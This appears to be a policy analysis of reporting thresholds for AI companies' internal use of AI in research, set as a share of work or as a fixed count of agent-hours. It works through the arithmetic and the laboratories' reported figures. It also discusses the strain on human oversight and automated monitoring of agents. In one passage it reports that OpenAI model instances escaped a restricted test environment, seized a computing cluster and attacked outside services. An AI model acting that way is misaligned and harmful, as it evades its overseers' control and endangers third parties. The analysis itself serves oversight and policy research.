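# Absolute and proportional thresholds for reporting internal AI use

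## Internal AI use and the two ways to set a reporting threshold

Companies that develop advanced AI models also use them internally, whether or not they have released them to the public, and increasingly to build the next generation of models. The internal use that worries policy researchers most is AI research automation, in which AI carries out parts of AI research and development. A government that wants to know about it could require a company to report once its internal use passes a threshold. The threshold can be proportional, such as AI doing 80% of the company's research work, or absolute, such as a million hours of AI labour a month. The choice affects which companies have to report, because a small laboratory that leaves nearly all its coding to AI could pass the proportional threshold but stay far below the absolute one, and a very large company could do the reverse.

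Published definitions of internal use differ, which affects how it is measured. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that earlier work limits the term to systems available only inside the developer. They instead count any model that does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to the risk reports that new laws require, take a middle position. They count unreleased models, and released ones that the company runs with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. There is good reason to leave release out of the definition, because if only unreleased models counted, a company's measured internal use would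 drop on the day it released a model, even if it kept using the model for the same work.

### What agents do in AI research

In Anthropic's early years, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as people did at any other technology firm, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Chatbots then began to help with short pieces of code. Researchers now hand whole tasks to agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents daily, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

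*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. The first is coming up with ideas and choosing among them. The second is designing an experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting data. The third is running the experiment, which can be as simple as starting the program, though a large experiment has to be spread over many machines and watched for signs of failure. The fourth is analysing the results, which feeds into the next round of ideas.

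Agents take part in all of this, but unevenly. OpenAI measured how much of the text its research agents processed went to each type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

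Proposing ideas is the stage with the least evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents were given an AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared findings on a common forum and tried again. The agents closed 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was a single project and the agents did not have to find the problem, so it is weak evidence of how well they would choose a research programme.

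Some internal use involves no agent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes companies using models at massive scale to grade other models' output, for instance to filter training data or mark solutions to problems. One participant from a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand simulated tasks for training future models. A rule that counted only agents could miss most of the grading.

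### Why outsiders see little of it

Companies usually use their best models internally before anyone outside can try them. Delaney and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it; OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. A model used internally may also have access to the company's codebases, training systems and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run). Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with how companies serve customers, which is at arm's length and with little access to sensitive data or infrastructure. The paper also argues that competition pushes companies to reserve for internal use the applications that are too valuable or too risky to offer outside.

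Outsiders can test a publicly released model, but they cannot count the copies running on the developer's own machines, so they depend on the developer to publish how much it uses the model internally. Toner and colleagues call these disclosures "patchy". They say companies have little incentive to collect the information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may select what they share to attract investment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found in a 2026 report on automated AI research that companies have no duty to disclose the vast majority of the relevant information. California and New York require plans for managing the risks of internal use, but those plans need not state how much research is done by AI.

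The figures that companies publish about their internal AI use are hard to compare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) observes that each company reports by its own metrics. Anthropic gave an absolute figure, about 30,000 agents at work at any one time, while OpenAI gave a proportional one, 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many researchers each company has and how long its agents run.

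### The units and the two kinds of threshold

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools, such as a code editor | A model reads a bug report, finds the faulty line, changes it and runs the tests |
| Instance | One running copy of an agent | Ten copies at work on ten bugs are ten instances |
| Agent-hour | One instance running for one hour; eight make an agent-workday | Ten instances running for four hours make 40 agent-hours, or five agent-workdays |
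| Token | The unit of text in which developers count a model's input and output, about three quarters of an English word | A 1,500-word memo comes to about 2,000 tokens |
| Compute | The calculation that chips perform, counted in operations (FLOP) or in hours of chip time (GPU-hours) | One chip busy for a whole day supplies 24 GPU-hours |
| Agent-to-human ratio | Agent-hours divided by human research hours | A team that works 20 hours while its agents run for 40 has a ratio of 2 |
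| Share threshold | A percentage of a company's own total | A company must report once AI does 80% of its research work |
| Count threshold | A fixed quantity, the same for every company | A company must report once its agents run for 1,000,000 hours in a month |

The thresholds in the last rows, 80% and 1,000,000 agent-hours a month, are trial values for worked examples, and nobody has proposed either. About 1,370 instances running day and night produce a million agent-hours a month.

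Agent-hours can add up quickly because one person can run many instances at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 its heaviest users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. A law would also have to define "running". Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If so, counting every open session would give about five times as many hours as counting only the time spent working. Agents can also start other agents, so the law would have to specify whether each of those counts as an instance.

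Measuring tokens or compute avoids some of these difficulties and covers grading as well as agents, but neither is a measure of labour. The nine agents in Anthropic's demonstration ran for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. An agent could use far less in an hour if it mostly edits text, or far more if it launches large experiments.

A proportional threshold measures AI use as a share of some total, which could be the code that the company adopts, its research work, its tokens, or its compute. Charnock and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers disclose what proportion of their internal inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) goes to the models they have deployed for privileged internal tasks. A company could be at 90% on one of these totals and 30% on another, so a threshold such as "80% automated" has to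 specify which total it uses.

The agent-to-human ratio has features of both a share and a count. If a company doubles both its research staff and its agents, its agent-hours double but its ratio stays the same, as a share would. But like a count, the ratio has no upper limit, whereas a share of code cannot pass 100% and moves very little once it gets close. OpenAI's ratio was 3.1 in mid-August 2026, and the company reported a ratio of 5.7 later that year.

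### Who is covered, and when they must report

A reporting threshold determines when a company must report, while a separate scope test determines whether the law applies to the company at all, for instance by setting a minimum revenue. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 places its duty to manage risks from internal use on "large frontier developer[s]". A company outside that class does not have this duty, no matter how much of its research is done by AI.

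A company that passes the scope test may still have nothing to report until it crosses a threshold. SB 53 has no such threshold. It requires covered companies to report on their internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, whatever their level of use. The trigger can also be something other than use. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Because this trigger depends on what the model can do, a company could meet it with a model that hardly anyone there uses yet.

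The two rules are easy to confuse, partly because a high count threshold works like a scope test. A firm of five people is unlikely to run a million agent-hours in a month, so a law with that threshold would exempt it without mentioning small firms. The same firm could pass an 80% share in its first week, so a law that used a share would need a scope test if the government wanted to exempt such firms.

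### What a government might want warning of

One reason to ask for reports is that AI research automation could speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI and the better systems find further improvements, with many copies working in parallel around the clock for as long as there is compute to run them. Governments would then have less time to prepare for new capabilities, some of them dangerous. Whether this will happen is disputed. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, some participants expected automation to compound and others expected it to stall on the tasks that AI cannot do. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. The measurements so far also conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking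 by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

A government might also want to know when human oversight inside a company is weakening. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work to check and the company may keep fewer people who know the systems well enough to check it. It could also narrow the gap because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its staff now review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity, with automated monitors covering the rest.

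The remaining concern is the AI workforce itself, whatever work it does. IFP recounts how, in July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A company with many capable agents has more that could misbehave in this way, and more that a malicious employee could direct. Delaney and colleagues consider both dangers. The agents' access also matters, because a few instances with access to model weights may be more dangerous than thousands without it. These risks are not limited to agents doing research. By around April 2026, OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting staff had also moved most of their use of the company's products to agents.

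These purposes may call for different thresholds. A company can increase its number of AI agents tenfold while people still check the same fraction of their work, and oversight can break down in a laboratory that runs only a few hundred agents.

Little appears to have been published on whether to set thresholds as shares or counts. Toner and colleagues list indicators of research automation, and Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, but neither group says at what level a company should have to report. IFP recommends that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draft thresholds for severe risk. Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing the choice directly when they suggest comparing the compute a company uses for internal inference with the compute it uses to serve customers. This comparison could help to separate automation from the company's growth. A count alone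 cannot do that, because it rises when a company hires more people who work exactly as before. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of threshold must rely on arithmetic, the companies' own figures, the texts of laws and bills, and the records of different kinds of laboratories.

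## What shares and counts each track: the arithmetic

It is easiest to compare the two kinds of threshold by writing both in hours. Let H be the hours that a company's researchers work in a month, and A the hours that its agents run. An agent-hour may achieve more or less than an hour of human work, so let q be the number of human hours that one agent-hour replaces. The AI share of the company's research work, r, is then

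r = qA / (H + qA)

A company with 100 researchers who each work 160 hours a month has an H of 16,000. If its agents also run for 16,000 hours and q is 1, AI does half of the research work.

H depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects, while Chan and colleagues would leave out staff who build products on top of existing models. A wider definition raises H and lowers the share. Estimating q is harder, because an agent's running time is a poor guide to the work it replaces. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 does not mean one AI did three people's research. An agent that writes in a minute what would take a person an hour has a q far above 1. q falls when an agent waits for input, repeats another agent's experiment or follows a dead end. Setting q to 1 simplifies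 the arithmetic but is only an assumption.

### Where the two thresholds meet

Call the share threshold r* and the count threshold A*. A company reaches r* when

A = H × r* / (q × (1 − r*))

With a share of 80% and a q of 1, this comes to A = 4H. So an 80% share threshold is the same rule as an agent-to-human ratio of 4, and the number of agent-hours it allows grows with the company's staff, while the count threshold stays fixed. There is therefore one size of company that reaches both at the same moment, and setting A equal to A* gives it:

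H* = qA* × (1 − r*) / r*

For the trial thresholds, H* is 1,000,000 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 250,000 human hours a month. At 160 hours per person, that is about 1,560 research staff. Companies with fewer research staff than this cross the share threshold first, and those with more cross the count threshold first.

| Research staff | Agent-hours a month at which AI does 80% of the work | AI share when agents reach 1,000,000 hours | Threshold crossed first |
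|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 99.9% | Share |
| 100 | 64,000 | 98% | Share |
| 1,000 | 640,000 | 86% | Share |
| 1,560 | 1,000,000 | 80% | Both together |
| 5,000 | 3,200,000 | 56% | Count |
| 10,000 | 6,400,000 | 38% | Count |

A five-person firm passes the 80% threshold with four or five agents running day and night. A company with 10,000 researchers would have to report under the count threshold while people still did most of its research.

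The crossover size depends heavily on the share the government sets. It is 1,560 staff at a share of 80%, but falls to about 690 at 90% and rises to 6,250 at 50%. It is also directly proportional to the count threshold and to q, so an error in q changes which threshold some companies reach first.

Changes in staffing also affect the two thresholds differently. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and its agents run for 160,000 hours a month, for a ratio of 2 and an AI share of 67%. If it lays off half the researchers and its agent-hours stay the same, the ratio doubles to 4 and the share rises to 80%. The company now has to report under the share threshold although it uses no more AI than before and its agent-hours are still far below a million. It could also avoid reporting by hiring researchers or reclassifying other employees as researchers.

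### Why shares flatten near the top

The share and the ratio carry the same information as long as q stays fixed, but they behave very differently at high levels of automation.

| AI share of research work | Agent-hours per human hour (q = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A company that raises its AI share from 90% to 99% with the same staff needs 11 times the agent-hours. At a share of r, a 1% increase in agent-hours adds about r × (1 − r) percentage points. That is a quarter of a point when the share is 50%, but only a hundredth of a point when it is 99%. Measurement error therefore matters much more near 100%. A company that can measure its share only to within two points cannot distinguish 97% from 99%, even though 99% requires about three times as many agent-hours per researcher.

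Pistillo and colleagues object to the ratio as well. They think that the common measures of automation have already saturated or soon will, and that any proportion between humans and AI will probably be inflated from now on. Their example is an OpenAI project on the Navier–Stokes equation, an open mathematics problem, which ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they produced about 880,000 agent-hours in under four days. In a company with 250,000 human research hours a month, the project would add 3.5 to the ratio. It would also take the company most of the way to the trial count threshold, so counts have the same problem. Averaging over several months would make either measure less sensitive to a single project.

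### Speed-up and the work that people keep

None of these measures gives the rate at which research speeds up. A common starting point for that is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 in a paper on large-scale computing, and which Pistillo and colleagues apply to AI research. Suppose a project used to take people 100 hours. AI takes over a part s of the work and does that part k times as fast. People still spend 100 × (1 − s) hours on the rest, and the automated part takes 100 × s/k hours, so

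speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is 0.8 and k is 10, people need 20 hours and the agents need 8, so the project is 3.6 times as fast. The 20 human hours remain however fast the agents become, so the project can never be more than five times as fast.

| Part of the original work automated (s) | Speed-up if k = 2 | If k = 10 | If k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
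| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that people and agents take turns. If they work at the same time, the speed-up comes closer to the limit.

When agents are fast, the last few points of automation matter most. The limit on the speed-up rises from 10 to 100 between 90% and 99% automation, while a chart of the AI share looks almost flat. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate most of its research and still wait on a single human activity, such as setting the research direction. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Pistillo and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that holding back becomes more and more costly for a company, because each further step gives a larger speed-up than the last. When agents are only twice as fast as people, though, going from 80% to 99%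 automation raises the speed-up only from 1.7 to 2.0.

The variable s is a share of the original work, measured by the time people spent on it before they had agents. This is different from the share of code that AI writes, which is above 90% at Anthropic. If coding took up half of that time, then s is 0.5 in a company where AI writes every line of code, and research can go at most twice as fast.

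The AI share of all research work, r, can mislead in the same way. Suppose that, for every 100 hours of original work, the agents do the 50 hours of coding and also write 400 hours' worth of tests, dashboards and small tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. AI then does 450 of the 500 hours' worth of work, so r is 90%, but s is still 0.5. The extra tools may be useful, but they don't speed up the original work. OpenAI has a similar reservation about its own figures on the amount of code, which it finds easy to collect but hard to interpret because their relation to research progress is uncertain.

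Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, define a threshold that does not rely on code or hours. On their definition, agents automate "most" of a laboratory's research and engineering once doing without the agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. How this relates to a share threshold depends on how human and agent work combine:

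- If agents and people can simply replace each other, output is proportional to H + qA. Giving up the agents costs qA and the layoffs cost H/2, so the company crosses the threshold once r exceeds one third.
- If very fast agents wait on people, as in Amdahl's law, laying off half of the staff halves output. Losing the agents is worse only if they have more than doubled output, which requires s to exceed one half.

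A company would have to estimate the answer, since none is likely to lay off half its researchers to measure it. That would make the thresholds hard to enforce, and Clymer and colleagues offer them as communication tools rather than triggers for action.

### Whether compute limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law, as applied above, leaves out chips. Researchers test many of their ideas by training or running models, which takes chips, and the agents run on chips too. A company with ten times as many agents and no more chips might only have a longer queue of experiments.

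In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort as depending on research compute and cognitive labour, which can be human or AI. How much extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits research effort.

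If the two inputs start with equal weight and labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same, research effort grows about 30-fold when σ is 2, tenfold when σ is 1, and just under twofold when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the formula for effort is Amdahl's law with s = 0.5, where compute takes the place of the work that people keep, so research effort could not more than double however many agents were added.

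Several researchers expect compute to be a serious limit. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and labour are complements in frontier experiments, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone will probably not accelerate AI progress. Pistillo and colleagues quote the AI researcher Noam Brown, who thinks that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of its current compute would probably make less progress than it does today.

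OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its available compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents and how much from chips. Chips seem to have been scarce that month. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, on 7 August, and in the following week the chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed chips went to experiments with other models, which researchers evidently had waiting.

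The best evidence on the other side comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent research organisation that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

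These findings have limits. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report most relevant to the dispute. The finding about training compute also does not show whether compute for experiments grew faster.

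METR's other figures are consistent with a bottleneck. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet progress was only 1.9 times as fast. If the twelvefold gain is real, Amdahl's law implies that staff work makes up only about half of what progress depends on. Chips could be much of the other half. However, the staff estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and may be too high. It also describes the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year.

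Agents could duplicate each other's work even if chips were plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ (lambda). If λ is 0.5, ten times the research effort gives only about three times the rate of progress. In the model, better technology both gets more AI research work out of the same chips (efficiency) and shrinks the part of the work that only people can do (capability). A count of agent-hours could reflect much of the efficiency gain, at least where it lets a company run more agents. The capability gain appears in s, which a share threshold captures only loosely.

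The evidence does not settle how strongly compute limits research. METR's result is hard to reconcile with the strictest view, that extra labour adds nothing without extra chips, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments grew unusually fast. The result also does not show that progress would keep accelerating if agents multiplied much faster than chips.

### Which measure suits which purpose

If a government mainly worries about oversight, the agent-to-human ratio is the closest measure of that concern. Suppose researchers spend a tenth of their time checking what agents do. Whatever the size of the company, they have a minute and a half to check each agent-hour when there are 4 agent-hours for every human hour, 40 seconds when there are 9, and less than 4 seconds when there are 99.

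This assumes that the number of people who check the agents grows with the research staff, which may not be true of a central safety team. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take them about two years to clear. If the team stays the same size, its workload rises with the count, and agent-hours per reviewer would be a better measure than agent-hours per researcher. These ratios measure only the strain on oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that a company may be able to check its agents and still decline to, for instance because of the cost.

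If the concern is the AI workforce itself, the count is the natural measure. Suppose one company has 10,000 researchers and uses 2 million agent-hours a month, while another has 20 researchers and uses about 317,000. The larger company has on average 2,740 agents working at any moment, and the smaller one has about 430. The ratio of agent-hours to human hours ranks them in the opposite order, at 1.25 for the larger company and 99 for the smaller. For this purpose, the count should also include agents outside research. The main weakness of a fixed count is that it would need revision as agents change, because a million hours of a future model's work could be far more dangerous than a million hours today.

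Neither the share nor the count alone tracks acceleration. The small company has a 99% share but may lack the agents and chips to advance the frontier, while people still do 44% of the large company's research despite its many agents. A company with 2,000 researchers and 30 million agent-hours a month would be high on both measures, with a 99% share and about 41,000 agents. A government worried about acceleration would most want a report from this company, though the amount of acceleration would still depend on how many chips it has for experiments.

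For this purpose, a government would also need a figure for compute. Chan and colleagues suggest the "capital share", a company's spending on research compute as a percentage of all its research spending. Companies could calculate it from ordinary accounts, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company starts a larger training run. Alternatively, the threshold could be defined by the acceleration itself. Clymer and colleagues include a separate threshold of this kind, which agents cross if they can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little compute and the help of only a handful of people. They note that agents may cross it at a different time from when most research is automated. A company could test for this threshold only indirectly, whereas it can read agent-hours from its logs.

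### Adding up several companies

A government may also want a total for the whole industry. It can add companies' counts if they define an agent-hour the same way and no two report the same agents. The total can be informative even if no company reaches the threshold. For example, ten companies with 900,000 agent-hours each would all fall below a threshold of one million, but their total would be nine million.

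AI shares from different laboratories cannot be added, and a simple average of them can be far from the combined share. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers has an AI share of 90% and one with 5,000 researchers has a share of 50%. The average is 70%. But the small laboratory has 144,000 agent-hours and 16,000 human hours, and the large one has 800,000 of each, so AI does 54% of their combined research work. A government could not calculate this from the two percentages alone.

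Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, though they warn that differences in how companies collect data could make the aggregates misleading. Governments could ask companies to report A and H separately, then calculate each company's ratio, its share for any value of q, and the industry totals. If a company reported only its share, a government that knew q could calculate the ratio, but not the number of agents or researchers.

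## What the laboratories report about their own use

Laboratories seldom publish both agent-hours and human research hours, the two quantities these formulas use, so anyone applying the trial thresholds to a laboratory has to make assumptions about the missing figures. These assumptions hardly matter for the count threshold at Anthropic, because the company is far above it. But a share can be above or below a threshold depending on what the total includes.

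### How much of the code AI writes

Alphabet and Anthropic have each reported their own measurements of how much of their code AI writes. Alphabet said in a 2026 statement, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By November the figure was more than 90%, according to an Anthropic announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

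The two companies also measure different things. Google's figure is for new code, a lot of which presumably has nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic's is for merged code, meaning code that staff have added to the company's shared codebase.

The share of code written by AI can vary widely depending on the total used. In a hypothetical laboratory, the codebase starts with 10 million lines, all written by people. In one month, staff write and merge 100,000 lines, while agents write and merge 900,000. The agents also write 4 million lines of throwaway scripts that nobody merges. AI has written 90% of the code merged that month, 98% of all the code produced that month, and 8% of the codebase. A law that set a threshold of "80% of code" without naming the total would let the laboratory choose among these three figures.

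Measuring the amount of code instead of the share doesn't help much. Discussing what Anthropic's code output implies about its research, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues on the LessWrong forum that if the rest of research is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only so far. A commenter calculates that output can at most double if coding used to take half of researchers' time and nobody writes code that research doesn't need. So if a company's output grows much more than that, either the bottleneck is weaker or some of the code is surplus. Another commenter reports something like this surplus on his team, which tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

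### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research is automated. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. Two of the levels matter most here:

- At AL3, "AI collaborates": agents do large parts of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and put the parts together.
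- At AL4, "AI leads": agents do most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve the result.

Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3 exactly, and Anthropic crosses a 50% threshold only if that work counts.

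Choosing between the levels takes judgement, because it depends on how closely someone directed the agent. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If the models had rated three-eighths of the AL3 work one level higher, the ratings would have shown AI leading half of the research.

A company-wide average can also hide how the work is distributed. A figure of 26% could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects and none elsewhere. The second case would worry a government more because those projects could run with little human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

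| Measure | Latest figure | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google that AI generated | 50% (2026) | At the line |
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 90% (November 2026) | Yes |
| Anthropic's AI research in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% (August 2026) | Yes |
| Anthropic's AI research that AI leads | 26% (August 2026) | No |
| OpenAI's agent-hours as a share of agent and human research hours | 85% (November 2026, with q = 1) | Yes |
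| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents complete on their own | 46% (October 2026) | No |

The last row is the success rate on tasks researchers chose to delegate, not a share of all research. The rate was 23% in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise.

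Measuring research ideas would give a much lower share than any of these. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

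### How companies divide their compute

Measuring AI use as a share of compute would avoid having to decide who wrote or led what, but little data is available. OpenAI's September report covers only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and breaks down the chips only by class of model. Chips for other models rose by 17.2% after the August restriction on Astra. Since that rise offset about 85% of the 59% cut in chips for Astra-class models, those models must have had about a quarter of the chips in this category before the restriction and about a tenth after it.

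Even that split covers an unusual period, because most of the Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks were tests of new safety and security measures. It also leaves out pretraining, the chips that serve customers and the chips that run OpenAI's coding agents. A share threshold for internal use would depend most on the chips that run the coding agents.

Chan and colleagues think that companies could report how they distribute their compute fairly easily, and that outsiders could estimate it from public sources. Outsiders could probably estimate a company's total compute more accurately than its distribution. A company's accounts may indicate how much it spends on chips, but the same chips can run both an agent doing research and a chatbot answering a customer.

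### OpenAI's ratio and its spending

eWeek explains that OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 in mid-August 2026 means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents started. If q is 1, AI did 76% of the research work (3.1 / 4.1), and the ratio of 5.7 that OpenAI published in November gives 85% (5.7 / 6.7).

On these figures, OpenAI passed the trial share threshold of 80%, a ratio of 4, in between. But this depends on q, the number of human hours an agent-hour replaces. At a ratio of 5.7, AI does at least 80% of the work only if q is at least 0.7. In August, q would have had to be about 1.3.

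The two ratios may not be comparable either. Pistillo and colleagues describe the November figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, the same basis as in August, but Infobae describes it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right, a researcher who works five days a week would have about eight agent-workdays for each day worked, and the AI share would be 89%. Changing who counts as a researcher would move the share by a similar amount. If only half of the human hours came from people doing research in a narrow sense, and all the agent-hours still counted, a ratio of 5.7 would become 11.4 and the share would rise to 92%.

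A government can't determine from the ratio alone whether OpenAI has passed the count threshold. At 5.7 agent-hours for each human hour, a company needs about 175,000 human hours, or roughly 1,100 research staff, to reach a million agent-hours in a month. OpenAI's measurements cover "most, but not all" of its agent use, so its true total is higher.

OpenAI also reports what its researchers' agents would cost at the prices it charges customers:

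| | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The figures for September and October appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The gap between the two rows makes the median a poor guide to the company's total. If a tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day in October, they alone added at least $2,300 to the daily average per researcher, almost as much as the median researcher used in a day. A threshold on spending would have to apply to the total or the average, since heavy users could double their use without moving the median.

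### What an agent-hour is worth

OpenAI's staff polls give some idea of q, though their results conflict. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

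Suppose agents and people can replace each other. If losing the agents would hurt as much as losing 40% of the staff, then qA is 0.4H. With A at 5.7H, q is about 0.07, and AI's share of the work is 29% rather than 85%. By this poll, OpenAI would also fall short of Clymer and colleagues' threshold, which corresponds to losing half the staff.

In the other poll, which Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If such an engineer gets as much done as a researcher, the agents are worth more than one extra person to each researcher. That puts q above 0.18 and the share above 50%.

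Both questions were hypothetical and the second sample was tiny. The staff in the first poll may have assumed that they would keep older agents, in which case their answers understate the combined value of all the agents. The polls are still a reason to doubt that q is close to 1.

### Counts of agents

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at any one time dates from August 2026 and covers research and engineering work. If that number held around the clock, the agents ran for about 22 million hours a month, 22 times the trial count threshold. If they spent 80% of that time waiting for a person, they still worked about 4.4 million hours, so Anthropic would have had to report whether the threshold counted running time or working time.

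The share of work done by AI at Anthropic is less certain because the human hours are missing. If q is 1, people would do more than a fifth of the work only if Anthropic had over 34,000 research staff, or over about 6,800 if the agents were idle 80% of the time. A smaller q would lower both numbers in proportion.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the company's monitors process 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each the record of an agent's session. Thirty thousand agents running all week produce about 5 million agent-hours, so if both figures covered the same agents, an average transcript would hold only three to six minutes of work. The transcripts come only from Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the real average may be longer. But if a law counted each transcript as an agent, the total would be thousands of times too high.

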